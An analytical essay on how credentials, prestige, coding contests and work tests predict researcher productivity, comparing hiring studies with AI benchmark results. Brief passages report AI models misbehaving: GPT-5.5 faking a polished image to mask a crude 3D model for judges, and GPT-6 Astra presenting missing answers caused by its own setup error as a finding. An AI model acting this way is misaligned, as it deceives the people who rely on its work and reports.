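Nearly all of these validity estimates come from studies of candidates who wrote their own applications and solved their own test questions. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence proposed that employers can learn from a signal such as a degree only if less productive people find it harder to get. AI makes these signals easier to get, often most for the people who would have struggled.

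Written applications provide the clearest measurement so far. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from the jobs site Freelancer.com to show that employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their applications to the job before chatbots arrived, but not afterwards. The paper also simulates a market where written applications carry no information. In that simulation, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

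Recruiters sometimes reward claims of skill that anyone could make. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) asked 1,725 people with hiring experience to choose between pairs of invented CVs. Mentioning AI skills raised the chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points, and adding a certificate made little further difference. The experiment can't show whether people who claim AI skills are better workers.

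The evidence on grades and coding screens is thinner. *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (Goutham and Gu, 2026) draws on interviews with 23 engineering and computing students and recent graduates in India, where companies recruit on campus using minimum grades, online tests and interviews. Many of the students used AI to keep their grades up. Before one exam, a student had it remove the explanations from the course notes, leaving only answers to memorise. Students had crammed like this before AI, but it now took one night and very little effort.

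One of them believed that 80 to 90% of candidates cheat in online placement tests. This is one person's guess, and people seem to suspect others of using AI more than they admit to using it themselves. In another survey that Goutham and Gu cite, about 60% of undergraduates said they used AI, and nearly 90% said their peers did.

Even a small amount of cheating can wipe out the benefit of a very selective test. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants for 100 posts, suppose 50 applicants are average engineers who use AI to get top scores. They would take half the posts, and the company's gain over random hiring would fall from 25% to about 15%. If 100 such applicants cheated, they would take every post and the gain would disappear (own calculation). An employer that hires half its applicants would lose much less, so unsupervised screening tests are riskiest for the most sought-after employers.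 Take-home tests are probably at least as vulnerable, because candidates have days to complete them unsupervised.

Supervision would stop most of this, but the test still would not resemble the job. The graduates Goutham and Gu interviewed said their employers expected them to use AI first, and several said the puzzles in placement tests never came up at work. A few companies had instead asked candidates to build an application with AI's help. This is closer to a work sample, but no published study appears to have measured whether it predicts performance better than a supervised test without AI.

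In the interviews, several students said they made sure they understood their work when they expected to explain it in person, and some of their professors allowed AI on assignments but then questioned students about the result. This suggests a cheaper safeguard for employers, who could ask candidates to explain the code they submitted and then change it while the interviewer watches.

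## Doctoral prestige and the place where a researcher works

For a research job, a candidate's doctorate and later papers usually count for more than an undergraduate degree. Both depend partly on where the candidate has studied and worked. In their study of career paths, Way and colleagues found that computer science professors in the United States and Canada published about 2.7 more papers in the first ten years of their careers for every ten places higher their department ranked. Professors at higher-ranked departments may have more ability, better training or more help. An employer who hires one of them away gets the ability and training, but not most of the help.

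### Ranking departments by who hires their graduates

Most studies in this field infer a department's prestige from hiring. A department counts as prestigious if other prestigious departments hire its graduates. An example shows how this seemingly circular definition works. Suppose three departments have hired 14 of one another's graduates.

| Doctorate from | Hired by A | Hired by B | Hired by C |
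|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 4 |
| B | 1 | – | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | – |

(Invented figures.)

If we rank the departments A, B, C, only two of the 14 hires move up the ranking, one from B to A and one from C to B. Every other order has at least four upward hires, so A, B, C fits best. With hundreds of departments, several orders usually tie for best, and researchers average each department's position across them.

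*Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (Way, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) uses a ranking of this kind for all 205 North American departments that award computer science doctorates. Only 12% of the professors found their first post at a more prestigious department than the one that trained them. The ranking correlates at about 0.9 with the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking. But it is based on hiring committees' preferences, so if they all overrate the same few departments, those departments will rank too high.

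Those preferences strongly favor a small number of universities. Eighteen universities trained half of all computer science professors, according to an article in *Slate* co-written by Clauset (2015). Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, looked at 295,089 professors in all fields and found that about a fifth of universities had trained 80% of those with American doctorates. University size explained only part of this. In computing, Blackburn, McKinley and Xie (2019) report in *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* that Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford awarded 11.5% of the doctorates from 104 ranked departments in 2014, yet had trained 43% of the professors at the top 25.

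Papers matter in hiring too. Way, Larremore and Clauset simulated the job market for each year from 1970 to 2011, adding factors one at a time to see which improved the predictions. The gap in prestige between a candidate's doctoral department and the hiring department helped most, followed by the candidate's publications. The simulation included only people who became professors, so it can help explain where they were hired, but not why other candidates didn't get a faculty job.

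### Four famous departments

Blackburn and colleagues found that authors at those four departments, which train so many professors, were about as prolific as other authors. They used conference papers from 1990 to 2012 in the database of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. In both groups, someone more prolific than 90% of the others wrote one or two papers a year.

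Among established authors, meaning those whose papers spanned at least five years, those at the 90th percentile wrote four papers a year at the four departments and three in the field as a whole. The top 1% at the four departments also wrote more than the top 1% in the field. But papers from the four departments had more authors, 3.9 on average compared with 3.4. When Blackburn and colleagues divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, established authors at the four departments did about as well as established authors in general.

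This seems to contradict the finding of 2.7 extra papers, probably because Way's team counted professors, while Blackburn's counted everyone who signed a paper, including students and company researchers. If a professor at MIT supervises more students than a professor elsewhere, and each student writes the usual number of papers, the professor's total rises but the average author's does not.

(The ACM study also gives a figure of 6.3 papers a year for each established researcher at the four departments. That seems to divide all of the departments' papers by the number of professors, so it credits the professors with their students' work.)

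The ACM data also leave out conferences that other organisations run, including NeurIPS, so they cover only part of machine learning.

### Same doctorate, different job

Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, tried to separate the effects of training and workplace by comparing pairs of computer science professors. Some pairs worked at similarly prestigious departments but had trained at departments of differing prestige. Others had similar training and similar publication records before they were hired, but took jobs at departments of differing prestige. The researchers also matched the pairs on age, gender, subfield and postdoctoral experience, and compared their first five years as professors.

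| | Similar workplace, different training | Similar training, different workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Extra papers for the person with the more prestigious department | no clear difference | 5.1 |
| Pairs in which that person published more | 52% | 57% |
| Extra citations for that person | 301 | 344 |

On average, researchers at more prestigious workplaces published more papers, but those with more prestigious doctorates did not. Way and colleagues conclude that the work environment drives productivity and that doctoral prestige has a limited role in predicting it.

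The contrast looks weaker in the percentages. The professor at the more prestigious department published more in only 57% of pairs, so a minority of very large gaps probably produced much of the 5.1-paper average. With 194 pairs in one comparison and 359 in the other, the difference between 57% and 52% is also not statistically significant (own calculation). The study gives better evidence for a workplace effect than for a training effect, but it can't rule out the latter.

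The way people got into the pairs also biases the comparison. A graduate of an obscure programme needs other strengths to win a job at a top department, so comparing that person with a colleague from MIT hides some of the advantage an MIT doctorate might give (the collider bias of the GRE studies). Among people with similar training, the top departments presumably hire those who look most promising, so the effect of that promise is mistaken for an effect of the workplace. Both biases make the workplace look more important and the doctorate less so.

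Tracking all graduates, including those who never become professors, avoids part of this problem. In *The Research Productivity of New PhDs in Economics* (2014), John Conley and Ali Sina Önder tracked economists who earned North American doctorates between 1986 and 2000. They counted the papers each graduate had published by six years after the doctorate, weighting journals against the *American Economic Review*, one of the best in the field. The median graduate of the ten top departments had published the equivalent of less than 0.03 of a paper in that journal.

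At every department, output fell steeply with class rank. Graduates at the 85th percentile of their class at Carnegie Mellon had published more than graduates at the same percentile at Chicago, Stanford or Berkeley, all of which ranked higher. The name of the department was a poor guide to any one graduate's output. These class ranks are based on later publications, so they do not appear on a transcript. Many economists take jobs at banks or in government where they have little reason to publish, so having no publications does not necessarily mean they do poor work.

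### More people in the group

If the workplace does raise output, the most obvious explanation is that researchers at some universities have more help. Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, using data on 78,802 American professors in 25 disciplines. They separated the papers each professor wrote with members of their research group from the rest. They counted co-authors as group members if they shared the professor's institutional address and weren't professors themselves.

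In 12 of the disciplines, professors usually lead a group and publish with its members. They averaged 1.92 papers a year, compared with 1.05 in the other 13 disciplines. Without the papers they wrote with group members, the averages were almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.78.

Students and postdocs at prestigious universities each published hardly any more than those elsewhere, but there were more of them. In the 12 group-based disciplines, the most prestigious tenth of the ranking had on average 4.2 times as many funded researchers per professor as the least prestigious tenth.

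Zhang and colleagues also looked at 778 professors who changed universities in mid-career. Three to four years after moving, those who went to places with more funded students and postdocs had groups with 0.9 more members than similar professors who went to places with fewer. This is useful evidence because the professors had comparable records before they moved. However, it measures group size, not output. Size and output are also hard to separate here, because the study counts students as members only once they have published with the professor, which makes a productive group look larger.

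Help from group members doesn't account for the whole advantage. For each tenth up the prestige ranking, professors publish about 0.06 more papers a year with group members and 0.04 more without them, so around two-fifths of the increase comes from papers written without them (own calculation). Zhang and colleagues call the increase in those papers modest and don't explain it. From the bottom tenth to the top, that increase would come to 0.36 papers a year, nearly half of what a typical professor publishes without the group.

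The explanation may also be weaker in computer science, the discipline closest to AI, than in most other fields. The most prestigious tenth in computer science has 13.2% of the funded researchers, the lowest share among the 12 group-based disciplines, compared with 31.6% in the biological sciences. Since each tenth contains about the same number of professors, computer science professors in the top tenth have only about 1.3 times the average number of funded researchers (own calculation).

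Larger groups also seem to bring diminishing returns. In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) studied 398 group leaders in the life sciences in Britain and found that doubling a group's size less than doubled its number of papers. Group size had almost no relationship with citations. If productivity means useful output per person, a group of 12 that writes twice as many papers as a group of six is no more productive, even though its leader's CV lists more papers.

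### Promise that papers don't yet show

The main alternative explanation is that prestigious departments hire people who would have done well anyway. Way and colleagues tested this by comparing the earlier publication records of 555 recently hired professors. Those hired by a department ranked ten places higher had written only 0.28 more papers in the five years before they started.

They also found little sign that departments push newcomers to match their colleagues, since only 39% of the newcomers ended closer to the department's typical output than to their own earlier output. Top departments did not get their results by removing weak performers either. About 72% of the 555 were still at their first department in 2017, and the proportion was similar at every level of prestige. That left the working environment as the explanation for most of the gap.

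The argument works by elimination, and its test for selection is fairly weak. Doctoral students publish few papers, so students with similar counts can differ greatly in promise. A committee that reads the work of two students with four papers each may see obvious differences that a count would miss. Way and colleagues reply that qualities that predict later output should also show up in early output. No doubt they do to some extent, but a rough count of papers would capture only part of them.

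Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Merit and placement in the American faculty hierarchy*, a study of archaeologists, found that early output didn't clearly vary with the rank of the department that hired them, but output over a whole career did. This fits the environment explanation, though the groups overlapped considerably. Garro-Marín, Kahn and Lang, however, conclude in *Do Elite Universities Overpay Their Faculty?* that elite universities pay high salaries because they hire the most valued professors. Professors who changed jobs got a raise whether they moved to a higher- or lower-ranked university, so other universities evidently thought they were worth the money. But a professor's market value may include a reputation that their former university helped to build.

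*Can they take it with them?* (2008), by Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda, is the best-known study of people who change employers. It followed star stock analysts at investment banks. Those who switched banks did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was largest for analysts who moved to weaker banks or left their teams behind. Analysts who moved to stronger banks showed no decline.

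The ratings came from polls of investors, so part of the drop may reflect lost visibility rather than worse work. Stars also tend to move after unusually good years, so some decline would follow even if they stayed. Neither easily explains why the analysts' results depended on which bank they joined, although stronger banks may have chosen better analysts.

The university studies overlap in authors and data. Aaron Clauset co-authored nearly all those that use hiring networks, and several of them analyse the same computer science professors with the same ranking. If that ranking or the professors' publication records have a flaw, these studies probably share it.

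### When the address earns the citation

Researchers at prestigious institutions have a much larger lead in citations than in number of papers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists*, studied 198,202 researchers in six fields who had been publishing for at least 15 years. Over those years, researchers at the top ten institutions in their field wrote 8.5% more papers than researchers elsewhere and received 62% more citations.

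Li and colleagues then compared researchers with similar numbers of co-authors, including similar numbers of very productive and highly cited ones. The gap in papers disappeared, with researchers outside the top ten publishing 2.8% more. Their citation deficit shrank from 39.9% to 19.9%. This comparison may adjust for too much, because good researchers attract good collaborators. The remaining half of the citation gap could be due to either better papers or a better-known institution.

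Hiring also gives prestigious departments an advantage in citations. New professors bring the ideas they learned as students, and most take jobs at less prestigious departments than the ones that trained them. Departments at the top of the ranking therefore have former students throughout the field who know their work and can cite it, while those at the bottom have few. This may also be why a prestigious doctorate brought 301 extra citations in the paired comparison but no more papers.

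Experiments on peer review show more directly that the name matters. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at a leading economics journal. The journal accepted fewer papers from top-ranked institutions when reviewers couldn't see who had written them. Favourable reviews of this kind would increase a professor's publications as well as citations, so they might account for some of the 5.1 extra papers.

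Howell and colleagues also tested an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 2024. They gave it ten papers from a leading journal, keeping the text the same but attributing the papers to invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. In every field, the model gave lower quality scores when the authors came from the little-known universities, but the effect on its recommendations to reject was small and uncertain. The result may not hold for newer models, but it matters because reviewers increasingly use AI. The researchers cite an estimate that language models had substantially altered up to 17% of the sentences in reviews at top computer science conferences.

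Citation counts and acceptances at selective conferences therefore partly measure the credential they are supposed to test. Studies of eminent researchers have the same problem. *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* reports that 47% of 100 prominent researchers in eight fields had been at one of the world's top 25 universities in their first five years, compared with an estimated 0.6% of all researchers, a ratio of nearly 80 to one. Ability, training, help and a prestigious affiliation would all raise that ratio, and their effects can't be separated using this figure.

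### Judging people who have had plenty of help

Researchers at a frontier lab have strong colleagues and more computing power than almost any university can offer. The studies above counted students and postdocs rather than computing power, but the same reasoning applies to any resource that lets a person finish more work. It is hard to know how much of what a researcher did at such a lab they would have done elsewhere. For this reason, Way and colleagues warn against directly comparing the productivity of professors at different universities. It would be fairer to compare candidates with colleagues who had the same resources.

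Strong colleagues may also have lasting effects. In Li and colleagues' data, about 40% of researchers who had worked early on with an unusually highly cited senior co-author were among the most cited 5% in their field by their fifteenth year, compared with 16% of those who hadn't. Some of this difference must be due to selection, because eminent scientists can choose their students. If strong colleagues cause part of it, people who have spent a few years in a strong group will keep some of the benefit after they leave, though they will lose access to the group's computers.

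A well-equipped lab should probably take the most care not to underrate candidates from poorly equipped places. Their records understate what they could do with more support, which the lab can provide. If two candidates have similar records, the one who had far less help is likely to be the better hire.

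## Solving set problems and doing open-ended work

Papers and citations reflect the help a researcher had as well as the researcher's own ability. A timed test avoids this problem because every candidate answers the same questions alone. But solving set problems is only part of the job at a lab.

In a test, someone else has already chosen the problem, and it has a solution that a strong candidate can find in minutes or hours and an examiner can check quickly. Productive work often has none of these properties. A researcher has to choose the problem, make sense of vague goals, coordinate with colleagues, keep the result working and know when to stop.

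### One project and the parts a test covers

Suppose a manager at an AI lab asks for a model that is "better at small languages". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models and human experts plan experiments, includes a sample task that could form the middle of such a project. The researcher has about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million to train a small language model. The score is the model's average error in predicting clean text, with every language counting equally.

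An obvious first experiment is to give each language an equal share, about 55 million tokens. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the model would train on every Zulu page between four and five times, including cookie notices and spam. It might be better to repeat only the good Zulu pages, or to give some of Zulu's share to other languages. The researcher can't look up which option is best and has to run experiments, each of which uses part of a fixed computing budget.

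A contest organiser could turn one step of this into a good problem. Contestants would get a million documents, each with a language, a length and a quality score, and write a program that takes under two seconds to fill every language's quota with the best documents. A strong contestant might finish in half an hour, without having to ask whether the quality scores mean anything or whether equal quotas make sense.

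| Stage of the project | Does a coding contest test it? | Does TasteVal test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the project is worth doing | No | No |
| Deciding what "better" means and how to measure it | No | No |
| Designing the experiments | No | Yes |
| Writing the code | Yes | No, an AI agent writes it |
| Telling a real improvement from noise | No | Yes |
| Abandoning an experiment that is going badly | Partly | Yes |
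| Agreeing plans with other teams | Rarely | No |
| Deciding that the project is finished | No | No, everyone must use the whole budget |
| Keeping the result working a year later | No | No |

(Own classification.)

A test can leave out most of a job and still predict who does it well. Olympiad scores predict later publications to some extent. Work samples resemble the job much more closely than ability tests do, but on the newer estimates they predict job performance hardly any better. The table therefore can't show how well contests predict productivity, which has to be measured with data on people who have both competed in contests and done the job.

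### Norvig's remark about programming contests

The best-known data of this kind come from Google. Peter Norvig, a research director at the company, said while answering questions after a talk that Google had applied machine learning to its own hiring and found that winning programming contests was "a negative factor for performing well on the job" (quoted in *Berksons paradox*, 2015). He suggested that contest winners are used to producing a solution fast and moving on, while the job rewards people who go slowly and make sure things are right. His remark spread on social media in April 2015.

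*No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (Furrow, 2017) traces the remark to a study from the mid-2000s. A team at Google had built a model to identify which employee characteristics predicted good performance, and participation in programming contests received a negative score. Furrow led engineering for Code Jam, Google's own programming contest, so he is well placed to know but also has a stake in the answer.

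The model recorded only whether someone had taken part in a programming contest, so the winner of the TopCoder Open, a leading contest, counted the same as someone who had lost an uncompetitive regional round and listed it on a CV. The study therefore could not show that winners in particular did badly.

The score was also hard to interpret because the characteristics overlapped. Furrow compares it with a model for predicting clicks on adverts, in which "the user and the advertiser were both in Germany" might appear to make a click less likely, possibly because German users who saw a German word had already received a larger bonus. Contest experience could get a negative score in the same way if contestants had already received points for something that often goes with it, such as a computer science degree. Furrow also recalls that senior engineers harshly criticised the study and that the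 project closed soon afterwards, but he calls this hearsay.

Norvig later withdrew the claim in an online comment. He regretted the confusion and explained that the correlation appeared in a small early data set and disappeared when Google gathered more data. He added that anyone who collects data on many rare events will find some spurious correlations and can make up a story about them. If an analyst checks 100 irrelevant characteristics at the usual 5% threshold, about five will seem to matter. People still repeat the story that contest winners are fast and careless, although the pattern it was meant to explain probably never existed.

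#### What a correlation of zero would mean

Contests may still be useful for choosing engineers, despite the corrected finding. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) points out that the original claim could not be true of the general population, because most people can't code. Google's data covered only people it had hired, and Furrow thinks the company gave contests too much weight in the early 2000s. Google hired him as an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, no experience and a good finish in Code Jam.

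If Google did rely too much on contests, collider bias alone could have produced the negative correlation. Suppose that among all applicants, contest results correlate at 0.3 with job performance, other evidence such as interviews correlates at 0.5, and the two are unrelated. An employer that weighted them correctly and hired the top tenth would find a correlation of about 0.07 between contest results and performance among its staff. If it gave contests twice the weight of the other evidence, the correlation among staff would be about −0.13, even though contest results are a useful predictor among applicants (own calculations).

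If contest results were completely useless and the employer still gave them double weight, the correlation among staff would be about −0.29. A correlation of zero would therefore be weak evidence that contest results are useful, if Google gave them a lot of weight. Nobody outside the company knows how much weight it gave them, so the data don't support much of a conclusion either way.

Selection probably explains another odd pattern that Norvig reported. *Interviewing* (2010) quotes his remark in Peter Seibel's book *Coders at Work* that one of the best indicators of success at Google was getting the worst possible score in one of the interviews. Google would normally reject a candidate with such a score, so those it hired must usually have impressed the other interviewers a great deal. The pattern doesn't mean that employers should look for people who fail interviews, since they would then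 hire some very bad engineers.

### Experts working on the same research task

Research taste, or skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort, is one of the things contests leave out. It is hard to measure because a researcher with poor taste and excellent coding skills may get the same result as one with excellent taste and poor coding skills. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, compared AI agents with human experts on AI research and engineering tasks, but both had to do the whole task. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that tests of this kind mix taste with skill at writing and running code.

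TasteVal separates choosing experiments from coding them. The researcher, who may be a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in words. An AI coding agent, the same one for every researcher, writes the code, runs it and reports the results without giving advice. The researcher then decides what to try next. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing time on a single chip or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first. The researcher sees scores on one set of data during the attempt, but the final score comes from a hidden set.

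Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for eight tasks, at least two per task. They had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Microsoft Research and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. They then worked for a median of 67 hours, much longer than any interview, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

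The experts' results varied widely, but Jaffe and Sherburn don't report whether people with more famous employers or degrees did better. The sample was probably too small to give a clear answer anyway. With 24 people, an observed correlation of 0.3 between a credential and performance would be compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6 (own calculation). Comparing experts across tasks is also difficult because each task has its own scale and difficulty, and there were only about three people per task.

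Still, all these people had relevant experience, and several had worked for employers that are very hard to get into. People whose CVs were good enough for the study evidently still performed very differently. Some of those differences may be due to luck, since the experts didn't repeat their tasks and one good early idea could change the result of a whole attempt.

#### What the strongest experts did

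In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied when they repeated the same training run. They later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. If two identical runs differ by 0.02, for instance, a gain of 0.01 is little evidence that a new method is better. Contest questions have one correct answer, so contestants get no practice at telling real improvements from random variation.

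The experts also usually changed one thing at a time and were more willing to abandon experiments. In the best attempts at each task, they cancelled about 11% of the experiments they proposed, compared with 7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and less than 1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (own calculations). Cancelling saves computing time when an experiment is clearly failing, but it isn't always the right choice.

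Experts had some trouble giving instructions. An automatic monitor rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague to carry out or too detailed about the code, with vagueness accounting for three-quarters of the rejections. The share rejected fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing time and the last ten. Researchers can apparently learn to brief this kind of assistant within days, so a short test of that skill would underrate many of them.

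All the experts asked questions about the coding agent's progress, with a median of 28 per attempt. AI models asked questions in only 69% of their attempts, with a median of four in those attempts. These questions are a small part of the coordination that a real project needs, but an ordinary coding test involves no coordination at all.

TasteVal's tasks are also only long enough to show how experts plan a week's work, and most research projects take much longer. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so TasteVal did not test whether the experts could choose good ones.

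### AI models on tests and at work

AI models make a useful second case because researchers can give every model the same tests and work. They can see how both weak and strong models perform, whereas an employer never sees the work of the people it turned down.

GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the same projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

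The index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder. One project is to make a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different stone, and another is to make a one-minute animated advert for a tree-care company. An AI's score is the share of projects in which human judges rate its work at least as good as a paid professional's.

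The difference between set problems and open-ended work doesn't explain the whole gap between 98% and 21%. Many of the projects involve design, video, architecture or sound, and most brilliant mathematicians would fail those too. The projects also come with a client's brief, and a professional has already completed each one, so the AI doesn't have to choose the problem or determine whether it can be solved.

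Open-ended projects are much harder to check than a mathematics answer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace human judges with an AI judge. The AI judge passed 17.9% of the projects by GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building interior, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see that the actual 3D model was crude. An employer who evaluates a take-home project by looking at the finished result could make the same mistake.

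#### Work closer to research

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its staff's work, including coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

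The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. The best experts in TasteVal checked the noise in their measurements first, which would have made this mistake less likely.

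*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tested met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two scorers on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch's tasks slightly understate what the models can do for its staff, because the team had already removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually complete it in one try.

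Jaffe and Sherburn ran the cleanest comparison, because they kept the subject the same and changed only how clearly they defined the goal. In four of their tasks, they told models that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and removed the data and scoring program that the models normally used to check their progress. They measured how efficiently each model used its computing time compared with the best expert. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

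Both models therefore lost about half their efficiency, or a little more, when the clear score was removed. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had a clear score when they did these tasks, so nobody knows how much their efficiency would have dropped without one.

To fill the gap, Opus 5.0 often built its own test from public data that resembled what it thought the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly tested itself on training data it had set aside, and those scores often predicted the hidden score poorly. The stronger model seems to have been better here at turning a vague goal into a measure, which is the second stage in the table above.

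Choosing the problem is harder to study because nobody can see how every possible project would have turned out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare AI-written research proposals. The team let the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only pairs the researchers felt strongly about. Even then, researchers agreed with the final choices only about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AI model Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

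These figures show why a lab would find it hard to write a test of problem choice. If experienced researchers disagree about nearly a quarter of the clearest cases, a candidate who "fails" such a question may simply disagree with the examiner, and may be right. The figures measure agreement, so they can't show who would have chosen the more productive project.

#### The drilled student

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered an explanation for the gap by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for about 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks AI models resemble the first. Hong and colleagues similarly write that developers sometimes train models for a benchmark as a school might train a pupil for the SAT.

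A high score after little practice suggests that a student learns fast, while the same score after years of drilling may mainly reflect the drilling. An employer can therefore learn more from a contest result if they know how much the candidate prepared. This doesn't imply that drilling makes people worse at research, and plenty of Olympiad medallists have trained hard and done excellent work.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan go further and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Epoch's results support the idea of a gap, but the evidence that it is growing is weaker. On four TasteVal tasks, Opus 5.0 was about nine times as efficient as Opus 4.5 without a clear score and eight times as efficient with one (own calculations), so the newer model had improved about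 as much on the vaguer versions as on the clear ones.

#### Better test scores usually go with better work

AI performance on paid work has also risen fast. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025, 15.8% by July 2026 and 41.3% in November 2026. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 have almost no room left to rise, so the gap between the two benchmarks will shrink if Remote Labor Index scores keep rising.

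Models that do well on one kind of task also tend to do well on others. The table shows six models with results on both the Remote Labor Index and TasteVal, two tests with very different content.

| Model | Freelance projects done as well as a professional | Efficiency compared with the best expert on TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 0.47 |
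| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | 1.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% | 2.30 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, apart from a tie at the top. Models that are better at animated adverts and engagement rings are also better at planning machine-learning experiments, which suggests that a fairly general ability has improved.

Opus 5.5's figure of 2.30 means that it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert to reach a comparable result. The best of about three attempts is a demanding comparison, since the best of three people is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean (own calculation, assuming a bell curve). But the advantage was mainly in speed. By the end of the attempt, Opus 5.5's improvement over a simple starting solution was only 14% larger than the best expert's.

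Benchmarks also predict these results well. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models' efficiency on TasteVal with their scores on Epoch's capability index and found that the index accounted for 95% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. That fit uses two lines, with the slope changing in December 2025, and a single line accounts for 85%. Both figures are far higher than any in research on hiring people, where a correlation of 0.5 (25% of the variation) would be excellent.

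Part of this very close fit arises because newer models have had more computing power and better training, so almost any two measures of ability will rise together between 2023 and 2026. A fairer comparison with hiring would include only models released at about the same time, and among those the pattern is much harder to see. The four best models on TasteVal score from 1.29 to 2.30, but their margins of error overlap so much that the order could easily be wrong.

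The ranking of the top models also depends on the subject. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. Someone who chose a model for programming by its mathematics score would have picked the wrong one. This resembles range restriction among a lab's staff. Tests easily separate strong models from weak ones, but small differences in score among the best are a poor guide to which will be most useful for a particular job.

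### Why models are a poor guide to people

The results for models can suggest ideas about people, but they can't show how well a hiring test predicts job performance. Most of the 20 models in TasteVal's main comparison came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and many were successive versions of the same product, so they aren't comparable to 20 unrelated job candidates.

Models also have combinations of strengths that people rarely have. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on its freelance projects did not fall as the time a human professional needed rose. Models can finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. An employee who can do that coding or art can usually manage many simpler tasks in the same field, so an employer can probably infer more from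 a test result about a person's other abilities than about a model's.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 solutions that other models had chosen as their best, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either, so the result does not show a limit specific to AI. The fixed goal and short deadline may have rewarded both people and models for combining known methods.

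Employers may find the design of these experiments more useful than the results. A lab could give some candidates a research task with a clear scoring rule and others the same task with only a vague goal. It could then hire some people from across the range of results in both groups and see which version better predicts their work a year later. This would probably be expensive, given Jaffe and Sherburn's average cost of $9,123 per expert attempt, though perhaps not compared with hiring the wrong researcher.

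## Who frontier AI labs employ and how they choose them

No frontier lab appears to publish figures on its employees' degrees, or on how those degrees relate to test scores and later performance. Outsiders have to rely on online profiles, conference papers and job adverts, which cover different groups of people.

### Where the staff studied

The ranking that puts Stanford first among the universities OpenAI's employees attended began as a chart circulating on X. Its data came from workforce.ai, which tracks and verifies online professional profiles. According to a Business Insider article summarised by Briefly, the chart is "not a full picture" of the workforce. It leaves out anyone without a usable profile, and those people may not be typical, since researchers whom rivals often try to recruit may prefer not to have one.

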